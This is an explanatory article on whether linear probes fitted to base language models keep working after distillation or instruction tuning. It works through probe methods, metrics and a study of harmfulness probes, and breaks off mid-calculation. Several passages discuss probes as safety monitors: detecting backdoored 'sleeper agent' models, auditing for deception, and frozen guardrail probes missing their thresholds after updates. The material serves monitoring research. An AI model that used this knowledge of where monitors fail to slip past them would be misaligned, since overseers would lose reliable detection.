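# Do linear probes trained on a base model still work after reasoning training?

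## What linear probes read, and how base models become reasoning models

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful, from the numbers a language model computes while processing the text. Researchers use probes to find out what information a model holds internally, and AI developers use them as monitors. Each probe is fitted to the numbers from one model, but developers continue to train their models. Many now train them to reason, which means writing out a long chain of intermediate steps before giving an answer. Anyone who uses a probe as a monitor needs to know whether it still works after this training. The question is also relevant to a wider disagreement about how deeply reasoning training changes a model.

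### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, which give each token a vector (a list of numbers) and then revise that vector in a series of layers, usually several dozen. These vectors are the model's activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta often used in this research, each vector has 4,096 numbers.

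A layer does not overwrite the vector it receives; it adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the activation at any position as a running sum:

activation after layer L = initial token vector + everything that attention and the MLPs added in layers 1 to L

Attention brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately. Interpretability researchers call the running sum the residual stream, and most probes read from it.

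*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains that attention lets each position draw on earlier positions but not later ones, and that the model produces its answer from the last position after the final layer. The vector at a sentence's full stop can therefore carry information about the whole sentence, unlike the vector at its first word. Anyone who fits a probe has to choose a layer and a position, and a probe fitted in the wrong place can miss information that the model represents elsewhere.

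### Two ways of fitting a probe

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran true and false statements of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]" through models of Meta's LLaMA-2 family. They recorded the residual stream at each statement's closing punctuation mark, using layer 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Each statement then had one vector x and one label, true or false.

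A linear probe computes a single score, w·x + b, by multiplying each number in x by the matching weight in w, adding up the products and adding an offset b. The probe outputs "true" if the score is positive and "false" if it is negative. The score depends only on how far x lies along the direction w, so an activation can move any distance at right angles to w without changing the score.

There are two common ways to find w. Logistic regression converts the score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and adjusts w and b to fit the probabilities to the labels, usually with a penalty on large weights. The other method needs no optimisation. It subtracts the mean vector of the false statements from the mean vector of the true statements and uses the result, the concept direction, as w.

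The two can differ. For example, suppose each activation has only two numbers. Truth moves an activation along the first coordinate, and a second feature, such as how often the city appears in print, moves it diagonally.

| Statement | Activation | Score from difference of means, w = (2, 0) | Score from logistic regression, w = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo is in Japan (true) | (3, 2) | 6 | 1 |
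| Toronto is in Canada (true) | (−1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
| Chicago is in Canada (false) | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| Hanoi is in Poland (false) | (−3, −2) | −6 | −1 |

The difference of means gets Toronto and Chicago wrong because the frequency of the city's name outweighs the truth of the statement. Logistic regression classifies all four correctly by using the weights (1, −1), which cancel out the diagonal feature. But the difference of means, though less accurate, finds the direction along which truth moves these activations, and logistic regression does not. Marks and Tegmark raise this as a weakness of logistic regression. They propose keeping the difference of means as the estimate of the direction and correcting the decision boundary separately, using the covariance of the data (how the coordinates vary together within each class).

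### Readable information and used information

If a probe does well on statements it has not seen, the information is linearly readable at that layer and position. This conclusion still needs a check, because a classifier with thousands of weights can fit a lot of noise. Barez and colleagues recommend a control task in which the same probe is fitted to random labels, to see how much better it does on the real ones. A probe's failure is weaker evidence than its success, because the model may hold the information in a form that no linear classifier can pick up.

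A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe found. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, called this a main limitation of the method and noted that early work had largely assumed the model did use it. An activation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

To find out whether a model uses a property that a probe can read, researchers have to intervene. In amnesic probing, they subtract each activation's component along w and check whether the model's behaviour changes. Belinkov describes such experiments on parts of speech and syntactic dependencies, where erasing a highly readable property did not necessarily hurt the model's performance much. Barez and colleagues point out that a null result doesn't prove the model doesn't use the property, since it may keep a second copy. Image models that count objects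 provide a cleaner case. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that probes could read the count accurately from certain final-layer activations, but swapping those activations between images did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, swaps changed the answer even where probes recovered little.

Marks and Tegmark ran the corresponding test on truth. They added each probe's direction to the model's activations on false statements and measured how far its TRUE-or-FALSE answer moved, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. They fitted the probes to statements about cities and tested them on statements about Spanish vocabulary. In LLaMA-2-13B, the logistic regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference-of-means direction scored 0.77, although both probes classified the vocabulary statements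 about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were nearly equal (0.55 and 0.58), so the choice of method may matter less in larger models, at least for this concept.

A probe can also rely on both information that the model uses and information that it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split activations into separate features and sorted them by whether the probe, the model's output, or both relied on them. Removing the features that both relied on flipped the output far more often than removing an equal number that only the probe relied on.

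A probe that can read a property from a model's activations may be good enough for monitoring. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave on a hidden trigger. A direction built from yes and no answers to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" identified the triggered inputs with an AUC (a ranking score on which 50% is chance) above 99%. MacDiarmid and colleagues suspected that the two groups of activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them, which makes the result poor evidence about how the model works.

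### From base model to reasoning model

Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned to predict the next token across a very large body of text. All later training is called post-training, and it can be done in several ways.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on example dialogues, which the model learns to imitate. Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT is a public model that has gone through SFT but no later training stages. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses it to separate the effect of SFT from that of later stages.

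Preference optimization trains a model on comparisons between answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the model learns to favour the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model on human comparisons and then train the language model to score well on it. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went through SFT and RLHF. These two methods produce most chat models, but they do not usually produce a reasoning model on their own.

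Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human judgement with a program that checks the answer, for instance against a mathematics problem's known solution. The most familiar algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeekMath model, according to *Knowledge is Not Enough* (2026). In GRPO, the model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct attempt then gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely,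 within limits on the size of each step. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to training. DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known public model produced by large-scale training of this kind, which came after a short "cold start" of supervised fine-tuning.

The last route is distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on reasoning text that a stronger model wrote. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 800,000 samples curated with R1. Tsatsos notes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) that this fine-tuning involved no reinforcement learning and that distillation is now the usual way to make small reasoning models.

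RLVR and distillation both produce what people call reasoning models. RLVR trains a model on its own attempts, while distillation trains it on hundreds of thousands of texts from a different model, so a result about one may not hold for the other.

### Why it matters whether a probe transfers

A developer who replaces a model with a successor, meaning any model trained further from it, can fit a new probe, but reusing the old one avoids gathering labelled examples again, recording the successor's activations and repeating the validation. Tsatsos points out that each of four widely used base models had at least two successors within months. Probes already have a place in safety work at the largest companies. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) mention in *The Persona Selection Model* that Anthropic monitors probes for traits such as deception and awareness of being tested when it audits models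 before release.

The theoretical reason is a dispute over what post-training does. An internet meme depicts the base model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, and the chatbot as a mask it wears. According to The RLHF Book, an online course on post-training, the blogger Scott Alexander gave the meme a serious interpretation in January 2023, which was that a base model can simulate many characters and post-training makes one of them, the helpful assistant, the default. Marks, Lindsey and Olah defend a version of this view. They are undecided about whether what lies behind the assistant has aims of its own or is a neutral simulator, but on either view much of the base model survives post-training.

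They also say where the picture might fail. They call the extent to which post-training only draws out existing abilities "very poorly understood", and they expect much more post-training to make models less like their base. Others think the picture fails under reinforcement learning. The forum post *How does reinforcement learning affect models* argues that strong reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever earns reward, whether or not any human-like character would behave that way.

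The superficial alignment hypothesis is a similar but more sober claim. Zhou and colleagues, who named it in *LIMA* (2023), hold that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with users. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for alignment, so they tested the idea with only 1,000. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, find two further arguments in the literature: fine-tuning can work while changing under 1% of the parameters, and sometimes a good prompt is enough without any training. They unite the three arguments by measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. They interpret the hypothesis as saying that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only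 a short one if it can use a pretrained model. In their experiments, a 151-kilobyte program was sometimes enough. Getting the best performance out of a purely pretrained model could take megabytes or gigabytes, but post-training cut that by orders of magnitude.

Opponents of the superficial alignment hypothesis look at harder tasks. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that a handful of examples fixed a model's style but left its mathematics and multi-step reasoning well below the level they could reach, and that performance kept rising as a power law in the number of examples. They call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) partly supports the hypothesis, finding that superficial changes accounted for most of the gain in safety but left a gap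 on mathematics and truthfulness.

The same argument has since arisen over RLVR. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) offers evidence that RLVR only sharpens existing skills. Given 64 attempts at each of 29 school mathematics problems that a small model had solved only after reinforcement learning, the original model solved every problem at least once. Longer training did add what the paper considers a modest real gain in reasoning. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues instead that RLVR strengthens simple steps, which lets a model put together chains of reasoning that were absent from the base model. Distillation may differ from RLVR, since *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that a stronger teacher extends what a model can solve in repeated attempts.

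According to Laubrock, the superficial alignment hypothesis implies that post-training should leave a model's representations largely intact and change the readout, which is how later computation turns represented information into an answer. A fixed probe, fitted before post-training and applied unchanged afterwards, tests the prediction about representations one concept at a time. It cannot settle whether post-training teaches new skills, because a model could learn a great deal of new mathematics while the direction that separates true statements from false ones stays the same.

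## How a transferred probe is scored, and why rotation need not break it

A fixed probe's score on a successor is hard to interpret on its own. An AUC of 0.80 might be much lower than the probe's score on the base model, or it might be the best any linear probe can achieve on that concept. A full test therefore needs three scores: the fixed probe on the base model, the fixed probe on the successor, and a refitted probe trained from scratch on the successor's activations.

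### The protocol

Tsatsos gives a clear example of the procedure, testing harmfulness probes on distilled and instruction-tuned successors of base models. For each prompt, Tsatsos records the residual stream after a chosen layer and averages it over the prompt's last eight tokens. Both models receive the prompt as raw text, without the markers that usually surround a user's message in a chat model, so they process exactly the same tokens. The fixed probe is a logistic regression trained on the base model's activations, and it is then used to score the successor's activations at the same layer. The refitted probe is a second logistic regression, trained on the successor's activations at that layer for the same training prompts.

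Before fitting, Tsatsos standardises each coordinate by subtracting its mean over the training prompts and dividing by its standard deviation. These means and standard deviations are part of the probe, so the same values have to be used on the successor. Suppose a coordinate has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in the base model. A value of 14 in the successor then enters the probe as +2. If the successor's mean on that coordinate has also risen to 14, standardising by the successor's own statistics would turn the value into 0 and hide the shift. Doing so would partially refit the probe, which would not happen to a monitor left in place after a model update.

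Picking the layer with the best test score would inflate a probe's result. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, excluded one of their own earlier plots for this reason. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) applies ten probes built on a base model to a successor. It picks each probe's layer by AUC on held-out examples from the base model and then freezes the choice.

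The figures in the next table are invented, but they show the three clear outcomes.

| Fixed probe on base | Fixed probe on successor | Refitted probe on successor | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 | The successor preserves the concept, as far as this probe can read it |
| 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.92 | The representation has moved, but the information is still linearly readable |
| 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.62 | The successor has lost linearly readable information at this layer and position |

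Real results often fall between the rows. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave models prompts that paired several entities with tasks, and trained probes to read which task belonged to the entity in the final question. After Olmo-3-7B, an open base model, went through GRPO training with a coding reward, the fixed probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 and the refitted probe's from 0.864 to 0.792. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that this comparison does not support attributing the refitted probe's loss of 0.072 to missing information and the fixed probe's further loss of 0.078 to rotation. One reason is that accuracy depends on the decision boundary's position as well as its direction, so some of the fixed probe's further loss could come from a shift.

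The refitted probe is also only an approximate ceiling, since it learns from limited data and can overfit. In one of Tsatsos's comparisons, which used prompts from a different source than the training prompts, the fixed probe reached an AUC of 0.763 on the instruction-tuned successor of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the refitted probe reached 0.735.

### AUC and d′

AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three harmful prompts the scores 2.1, 0.7 and −0.2, and three safe prompts the scores 0.4, −0.5 and −1.3. The harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible harmful-safe pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Calculating AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold, and adding a constant to every score would not change the result.

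The other common measure, d′ ("d-prime"), comes from signal detection theory. It is the distance between the mean scores of the two classes, divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the scores within each class. If the scores in both classes follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread σ, either measure determines the other. Take one random harmful prompt and one random safe prompt and subtract the second score from the first. The difference is also Gaussian. Its mean is d′σ, and its spread is σ√2, because the variances of independent quantities add up. The harmful prompt scores higher whenever the difference is above zero, which gives

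AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard Gaussian that lies below z. Turned round, the formula is d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC).

Converting AUC to d′ is useful because AUC compresses differences near the top of its scale. A fall in AUC from 0.90 to 0.88 lowers d′ from 1.81 to 1.66, a loss of 8%, and a fall from 0.99 to 0.98 lowers it by 12%. Tsatsos therefore converts both probes' AUCs on the successor model into d′ and divides the fixed probe's value by the refitted probe's, which gives the share of the available separation that the fixed probe still captures.

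### What a rotation costs

We can treat each class of activations as a round Gaussian cloud, with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. The vector δ, of length D, runs from one cloud's mean to the other's. In the base model, the probe's unit vector w points in the same direction as δ, so the mean scores differ by D and d′ = D/σ.

Now suppose that further training turns δ by an angle θ and changes nothing else, while the probe stays where it was. The distance between the mean scores is w·δ, which equals D cos θ. The scores within each class still have spread σ, because a round cloud is equally wide along every line through it. So

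new d′ = (D cos θ)/σ = old d′ · cos θ

The next table works this out for classes that start two units of spread apart, and for classes that start four apart.

| Rotation | cos θ | d′, starting at 2 | AUC, starting at d′ = 2 | AUC, starting at d′ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.998 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 1.73 | 0.89 | 0.993 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

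The cosine is nearly flat around zero, so a rotation of up to 30° hurts the probe only slightly, and even less if the classes were far apart to begin with. The rotations of 17° to 35° that Tsatsos measured would leave 96% to 82% of the separation under these assumptions. Such angles are also smaller than intuition suggests. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two directions picked at random are almost always within a few degrees of a right angle, so two directions are very unlikely to be only 35° apart by chance.

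Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, prove a close parallel inside a single network. Their probe learns to tell squares from circles using red shapes only and then has to classify blue ones. Its error rate on the blue shapes is approximately

Φ(−½ · (D/σ) · α)

where D is the distance between the mean activations of blue squares and blue circles, σ is the spread of the blue scores, and α is the cosine between the red and blue concept directions. If D/σ is 2, the error rate is 16% when the directions agree, 19% when they are 30° apart and 31% at 60°. On synthetic data, the formula closely matched the errors of probes on a trained network. But the proof first centres the blue activations on their own midpoint. A fixed probe on a successor gets no such help, and its threshold can end up in the wrong place.

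### Rotation and shift

Suppose probe scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the mean is −1 for safe prompts and +1 for harmful prompts, and the threshold is 0. The probe flags 84% of the harmful prompts and 16% of the safe ones. Further training then adds the same vector to every activation, which raises every score by 1. The mean score for safe prompts is now at the threshold, so the probe flags 50% of them, along with 98% of the harmful prompts. The AUC is still 0.92 because the classes are as far apart as before. A shift of the same size in the other direction would cut false alarms to 2%, but the probe would miss half of the harmful prompts.

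A new threshold fully corrects a pure shift, but it can't restore separation that the probe has lost to a rotation. A study's findings therefore depend on which metric it uses. In this example, with equal numbers of safe and harmful prompts, accuracy falls from 84% to 74%, which could be mistaken for lost information. AUC doesn't change, even though the probe now flags half of all harmless requests. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that this also happens in practice. After some updates, refitting the probe changed AUC by a median of no more than 0.01, but the old threshold missed its target false-positive rate.

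### Movement that does not reach the probe

The cos θ formula assumes that the probe points along the concept direction and that the activation clouds are round. Neither assumption holds exactly for real activations.

Moving an activation at right angles to w doesn't change the probe's score. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) use the term "probe-invisible subspace" for the directions that don't affect any score in a set of probes. For a single probe on Llama-3.1-8B, this subspace has 4,095 of the 4,096 dimensions. Suppose w is (1, 0, 0), and the difference between the class means, δ, is (2, 2, 0) in the base model and (2, 0, 2) in the successor. The concept direction has turned by 60°, but w·δ is 2 in both models. If the spread along w hasn't changed either, the probe separates the classes as well as before. Logistic regression can easily produce such a probe, because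 it puts little weight on coordinates where the classes differ but the noise is large. Tsatsos's fixed probes kept more separation on the distilled successors than cos θ predicts, which would fit a rotation partly at right angles to the probes.

The shape of the clouds matters as well. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, use the general formula, in which the spread is the one along the probe's own direction:

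d′ = w·δ / √(wᵀΣw)

Here Σ is the average of the two classes' covariance matrices. AUC is still Φ(d′/√2) if the scores in each class are Gaussian, and the best linear probe has a d′ of √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

In one example, a successor's class means are 2 apart, and its concept direction has turned 30° from the first coordinate toward the second. The fixed probe reads only the first coordinate, where the spread is 1, so its d′ is 1.73. With the angle held at 30°, the fraction of a refitted probe's d′ that the fixed probe keeps depends on the spread in the second coordinate. If that spread is 1, equal to that in the first coordinate, the fixed probe keeps 87%. If it is 3, the fixed probe keeps 98%, because the second coordinate is too noisy to help any probe much. If it is one third, the fixed probe keeps only 50%, because a refitted probe gains so much from the second coordinate.

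### Why cosines mislead

The angle between two directions also depends on how the coordinates are scaled. Residual streams contain a few coordinates with very large values, which dominate the raw cosine. Suppose the difference between the class means is (50, 1, 0) in the base model and (50, 0, 1) in the successor. The cosine is 0.9996, so there seems to be no rotation. But if activations typically vary by 50 along the first coordinate and by 1 along the others, dividing by these amounts gives (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), which are 60° apart.

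For one pair of models, Tsatsos got raw cosines from 0.63 to 0.99, depending on which prompts were in the training set, and declined to interpret them. The angles in the study come from dividing both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations. Using each model's own standard deviations instead would have changed the cosines by at most 0.013 at the chosen layers, so this choice hardly matters.

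A deeper problem is that models that behave identically can have different internal coordinates. Lee and Kondor prove that if two models give identical output scores on every input, then under mild conditions the final-layer activations of one are an affine transformation of the other's, meaning some combination of rotating, stretching and moving the whole space. Any probe on the first model has a counterpart on the second with different weights and the same scores. In *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us*, Nielsen and Grivas prove a similar result, that two models can give the same next-token probabilities on every input and still have different cosines between the vectors they use to score possible next tokens. A fixed probe keeps its old weights, so in principle it could fail on a successor that behaves exactly like the base model.

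Comparing the weights of a fixed probe with those of a refitted one is no safer. If two coordinates always have the same value, the probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) give identical scores, though the cosine between them is 0. Real activations have thousands of partly redundant coordinates. A few hundred prompts are too few to determine how to divide the weight among them, so the division depends on the penalty on large weights and on chance. Tsatsos's probes had weight cosines of 0.67 to 0.77 between base models and their distilled successors, lower than the cosines for the concept directions. Tsatsos treats these as lower bounds on agreement, because the study didn't measure how much two probes fitted to the same model would differ.

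Ying and colleagues recommend a cosine that takes the data into account, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) · √(vᵀΣv))

Here Σ is the covariance of the test activations from both classes together. The formula gives the correlation between the scores that probes u and v assign to the same activations. If the first coordinate has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, the probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but their scores have a correlation of 0.98.

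To test the measure, Ying and colleagues trained probes on 24 datasets, covering truthfulness, gender and general language tasks, and applied them to other datasets. They compared each transferred probe with one trained on the target data. The ordinary cosine between the two accounted for 6% to 72% of the variation in the transferred probe's AUC, depending on the model, layer and type of task. The weighted cosine accounted for at least 93%, though this fell to 79% when the comparison probe was a difference of means.

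These probes were transferred between datasets within one model, but the same algebra would apply to a successor model's activations. The weighted cosine has limited practical use, though, because it requires labelled examples from the target, and anyone who has those can measure the fixed probe's AUC directly.

### Describing a probe by examples

If coordinates are the problem, one solution is to describe a probe without them. In work for the MATS research programme, Leask and Al Moubayed decompose a probe's direction into a weighted sum of as few as 10 model activations, and report that the resulting probe does its task as well as the original.

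The earlier paper *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) shows how to find such a sum. Its method keeps a dictionary of recorded activations, each labelled with the prompt and token that produced it. To decompose a new vector, it picks the dictionary entry that correlates most strongly with the vector, subtracts the part that this entry accounts for, and repeats on the remainder. The labels let the result transfer to another model, because one can run the same prompt through both models even though their activations can't be compared directly.

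Suppose prompts A and B have the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the base model, and the probe is A minus B, or (1, −1). A third prompt with the activation (2, 0.5) scores 1.5. Further training then rotates the whole space by 90°, so that A becomes (0, 1), B becomes (−1, 0) and the third prompt becomes (−0.5, 2). The old weights now give the third prompt a score of −2.5, which has the wrong sign. Recomputing A minus B from the new activations gives (1, 1), which restores the score of 1.5 without any newly labelled examples.

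Leask and Al Moubayed say that their decomposed probes are invariant to affine transformations in general. They also show that a simple transformation of subspaces partly explains some cases where a base model's probe does poorly on a fine-tuned model. They conclude that the structure of the representation space changes less than other methods indicate, though their results don't rule out real changes. When the fixed probe fails and the refitted one works, as in the second row of the table of outcomes, the failure may therefore reflect little more than a change of coordinates.

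Other work relies on simple maps between models. *Linear Maps for Cross-Model Finetuning Transfer* (2025) uses linear transformations to transfer fine-tuned performance to base models. Lee and Kondor moved safety monitors from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B, a model from a different developer, without labels for the second model. They aligned only the part of the activations that their probes could read.

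### Controls

The comparison is only fair if both models process the same text. Tsatsos ensured this by using raw prompts, which meant running the instruction-tuned models outside their usual chat format. This is harder when a probe is applied to a model's own reasoning, because each model writes something different. Researchers can run one recorded text through both models, but then at least one of them is processing text it would not have written. They also need to check that the successor's activations changed at all. Tsatsos left out a set of models trained by reinforcement learning alone because their activations had barely changed, so testing a probe on them could not show whether it still works after a change.

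To compare the harmfulness direction's rotation with that of other directions, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from the same prompts, using labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five of the labels covered every way to split the eight groups of prompts into two sets of four. The other three recorded whether a prompt began with "How", whether it contained a capitalised word after the first, and whether it was longer than the median. Under distillation, the harmfulness direction turned about as far as the controls, so its rotation does not suggest that training singled it out.

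Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks with random labels in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each distinct word a random label and kept that label wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by learning the assignments itself. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), control probes trained on shuffled labels for a parity task stayed between 49.8% and 50.2% accuracy, against a baseline of 50%, while probes trained on the real labels got almost everything right.

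A shuffled-label control can rule out a suspected shortcut only if the shuffle preserves that shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict success or failure from activations along a chain of reasoning. If success is more common at some positions in the chain, a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate the same. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels still beat the control probes by an average of 0.28 AUC in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

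Comparing a probe with a classifier that uses only the prompt's text shows how much the activations add. Tsatsos trained several such classifiers on the same prompts as the probes, using counts of words, word pairs and sequences of three to five characters, and another using only the prompt's length. The prompts are hard to classify by vocabulary because alarming words occur in both classes. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, but "How can I kill a person?" is not. This baseline matters more for transfer than for ordinary probing. A text-based classifier scores the same for every successor because the text never changes. A probe that only detects alarming words could also transfer almost perfectly, because any successor still has to represent those words, so its success would be very little evidence that the concept of harm survived.

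## Harmfulness probes on distilled reasoning models

Until recently, the evidence that a probe can still work after post-training came mostly from instruction tuning. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, found that probes fitted to base models could sometimes predict answers that the instruction-tuned versions normally refuse to give. Tsatsos knew of no study that had tested a fixed harmfulness probe on a distilled reasoning model, and published one in October 2026. The probes separated unsafe from safe prompts about as well after distillation as before, even though the concept direction had turned by more than 30°. It is less clear that the probes detect harm itself.

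### Four base models and eight successors

The study starts from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models (Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B). Each has two successors, a DeepSeek-R1 distillation and the developer's own instruction-tuned chat model. In a preliminary run, distillation changed the activations considerably, with an average cosine similarity of 0.79 to 0.96 between a base model and its distilled successor on the same prompt. Activations barely changed in checkpoints trained by reinforcement learning alone.

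The training prompts come from *XSTest* (2023), a test set designed to catch chat models that refuse safe requests because they look like unsafe ones. It has 250 safe prompts of ten types, such as figurative language, historical events and the privacy of fictional characters. The other 200 prompts are unsafe and use the same alarming words. Each label records whether a well-calibrated model should refuse the prompt, which may differ from what a given model does.

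Tsatsos merged each safe prompt type with the unsafe type that shares its vocabulary, because a random split would have put prompts very similar to each test prompt into the training data. This produced eight groups of 50 or 75 prompts, and each group served once as the test set for a probe trained on the other seven. Tsatsos also chose the layer using only the seven training groups. At every layer, a difference-of-means classifier was trained on six of them and tested on the seventh, with each group held out in turn, and the layer with the best average result was selected. For Llama-3.1-8B, the selected layer ranged from 12 to 23 (out of 32), depending on the test group.

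### Accuracy before and after

The table gives AUCs on XSTest, averaged over the eight test groups.

| Base model | Successor | Fixed probe on base | Fixed probe on successor | Refitted probe on successor | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Instruction-tuned | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
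| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruction-tuned | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

Before rounding, the change in the fixed probe's AUC ranges from −0.011 to +0.010 on the distilled models and from −0.006 to +0.027 on the instruction-tuned ones. The fixed probe probably does better on some successors than on the base model because the successors separate the two classes better. In all eight cases, the probe refitted on the successor scores higher there than the original probe did on the base model.

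The comparison with the base model therefore also makes the fixed probe look somewhat better than it is. The probe kept its old accuracy but missed part of an improvement that a new probe would have picked up. It scores lower than the refitted probe every time, by 0.006 to 0.033 on the distilled models and by 0.010 to 0.027 on the others. The fixed probe is good enough for an auditor who only needs the original accuracy, but one who wants the best available monitor still has a reason to refit.

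The XSTest results don't rule out a modest loss. The 95% interval for the change extends to −0.045 for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to −0.034 for the distilled Llama model. These intervals are also too narrow, because they were calculated as if the eight rounds were independent, although any two rounds share six of their seven training groups. The loss also varied by type of prompt. When Tsatsos repeated the test with one fixed layer per base model, the Llama probe's average loss on the distilled model was 0.019, but its loss was 0.125 on prompts about historical events and 0.062 on those about privacy.

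A second test avoids the problem of overlapping rounds by using prompts from other datasets. Most came from OR-Bench, a large benchmark for over-refusal, meaning the refusal of harmless requests (*OR-Bench*, 2024). Tsatsos took 1,319 of its prompts that sound harmful but that the benchmark's moderation had judged safe, and 655 that it had judged toxic. Another 500 were ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public training set, bringing the total to 2,474. Tsatsos trained the probes on all 450 XSTest prompts and none of the new ones.

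In distinguishing toxic prompts from those that only sound harmful, the fixed probe's AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.042 on the four distilled models and by +0.011 to +0.053 on the instruction-tuned ones. Among the distilled models, only the gain for Llama-3.1-8B and the loss of 0.015 for Qwen2.5-32B were too large to attribute to the sample of prompts. That loss is small, and the agreement between two quite different prompt sets is better evidence than any single interval on XSTest.

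### How far the direction turned

Distillation rotated the concept direction by 30.5° to 35.1°, and instruction tuning rotated it by 17.1° to 33.6°. The size of the rotation predicted the change in the probe's AUC poorly. Qwen2.5-14B's direction rotated almost twice as far under distillation as under instruction tuning, yet the AUC rose in both cases. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, distillation and instruction tuning rotated the direction by nearly the same angle, and the AUC fell slightly both times. The rotation appears at every layer of every network, so it isn't specific to the chosen layers.

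Distillation also rotated the 38 control directions, which are unrelated to safety, by similar amounts. In three of the four families, the harmfulness direction rotated further than all 35 controls from arbitrary splits of the prompt groups, and in Qwen2.5-Math-7B it rotated less than all of them. The margins were only about 0.01 in cosine. The direction that separates long prompts from short ones rotated further than the harmfulness direction in every family. Without controls, a developer who measured a 35° rotation of a safety-related direction could easily mistake it for damage to the model's safety training.

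### Llama-3.1-8B, worked through

The distilled Llama model has the largest rotation in the study and the largest loss on XSTest, so it is a good case for checking the cos θ rule from the previous section. The fixed probe has an AUC of 0.897 on the successor and the refitted probe 0.930. Converting both to d′ gives

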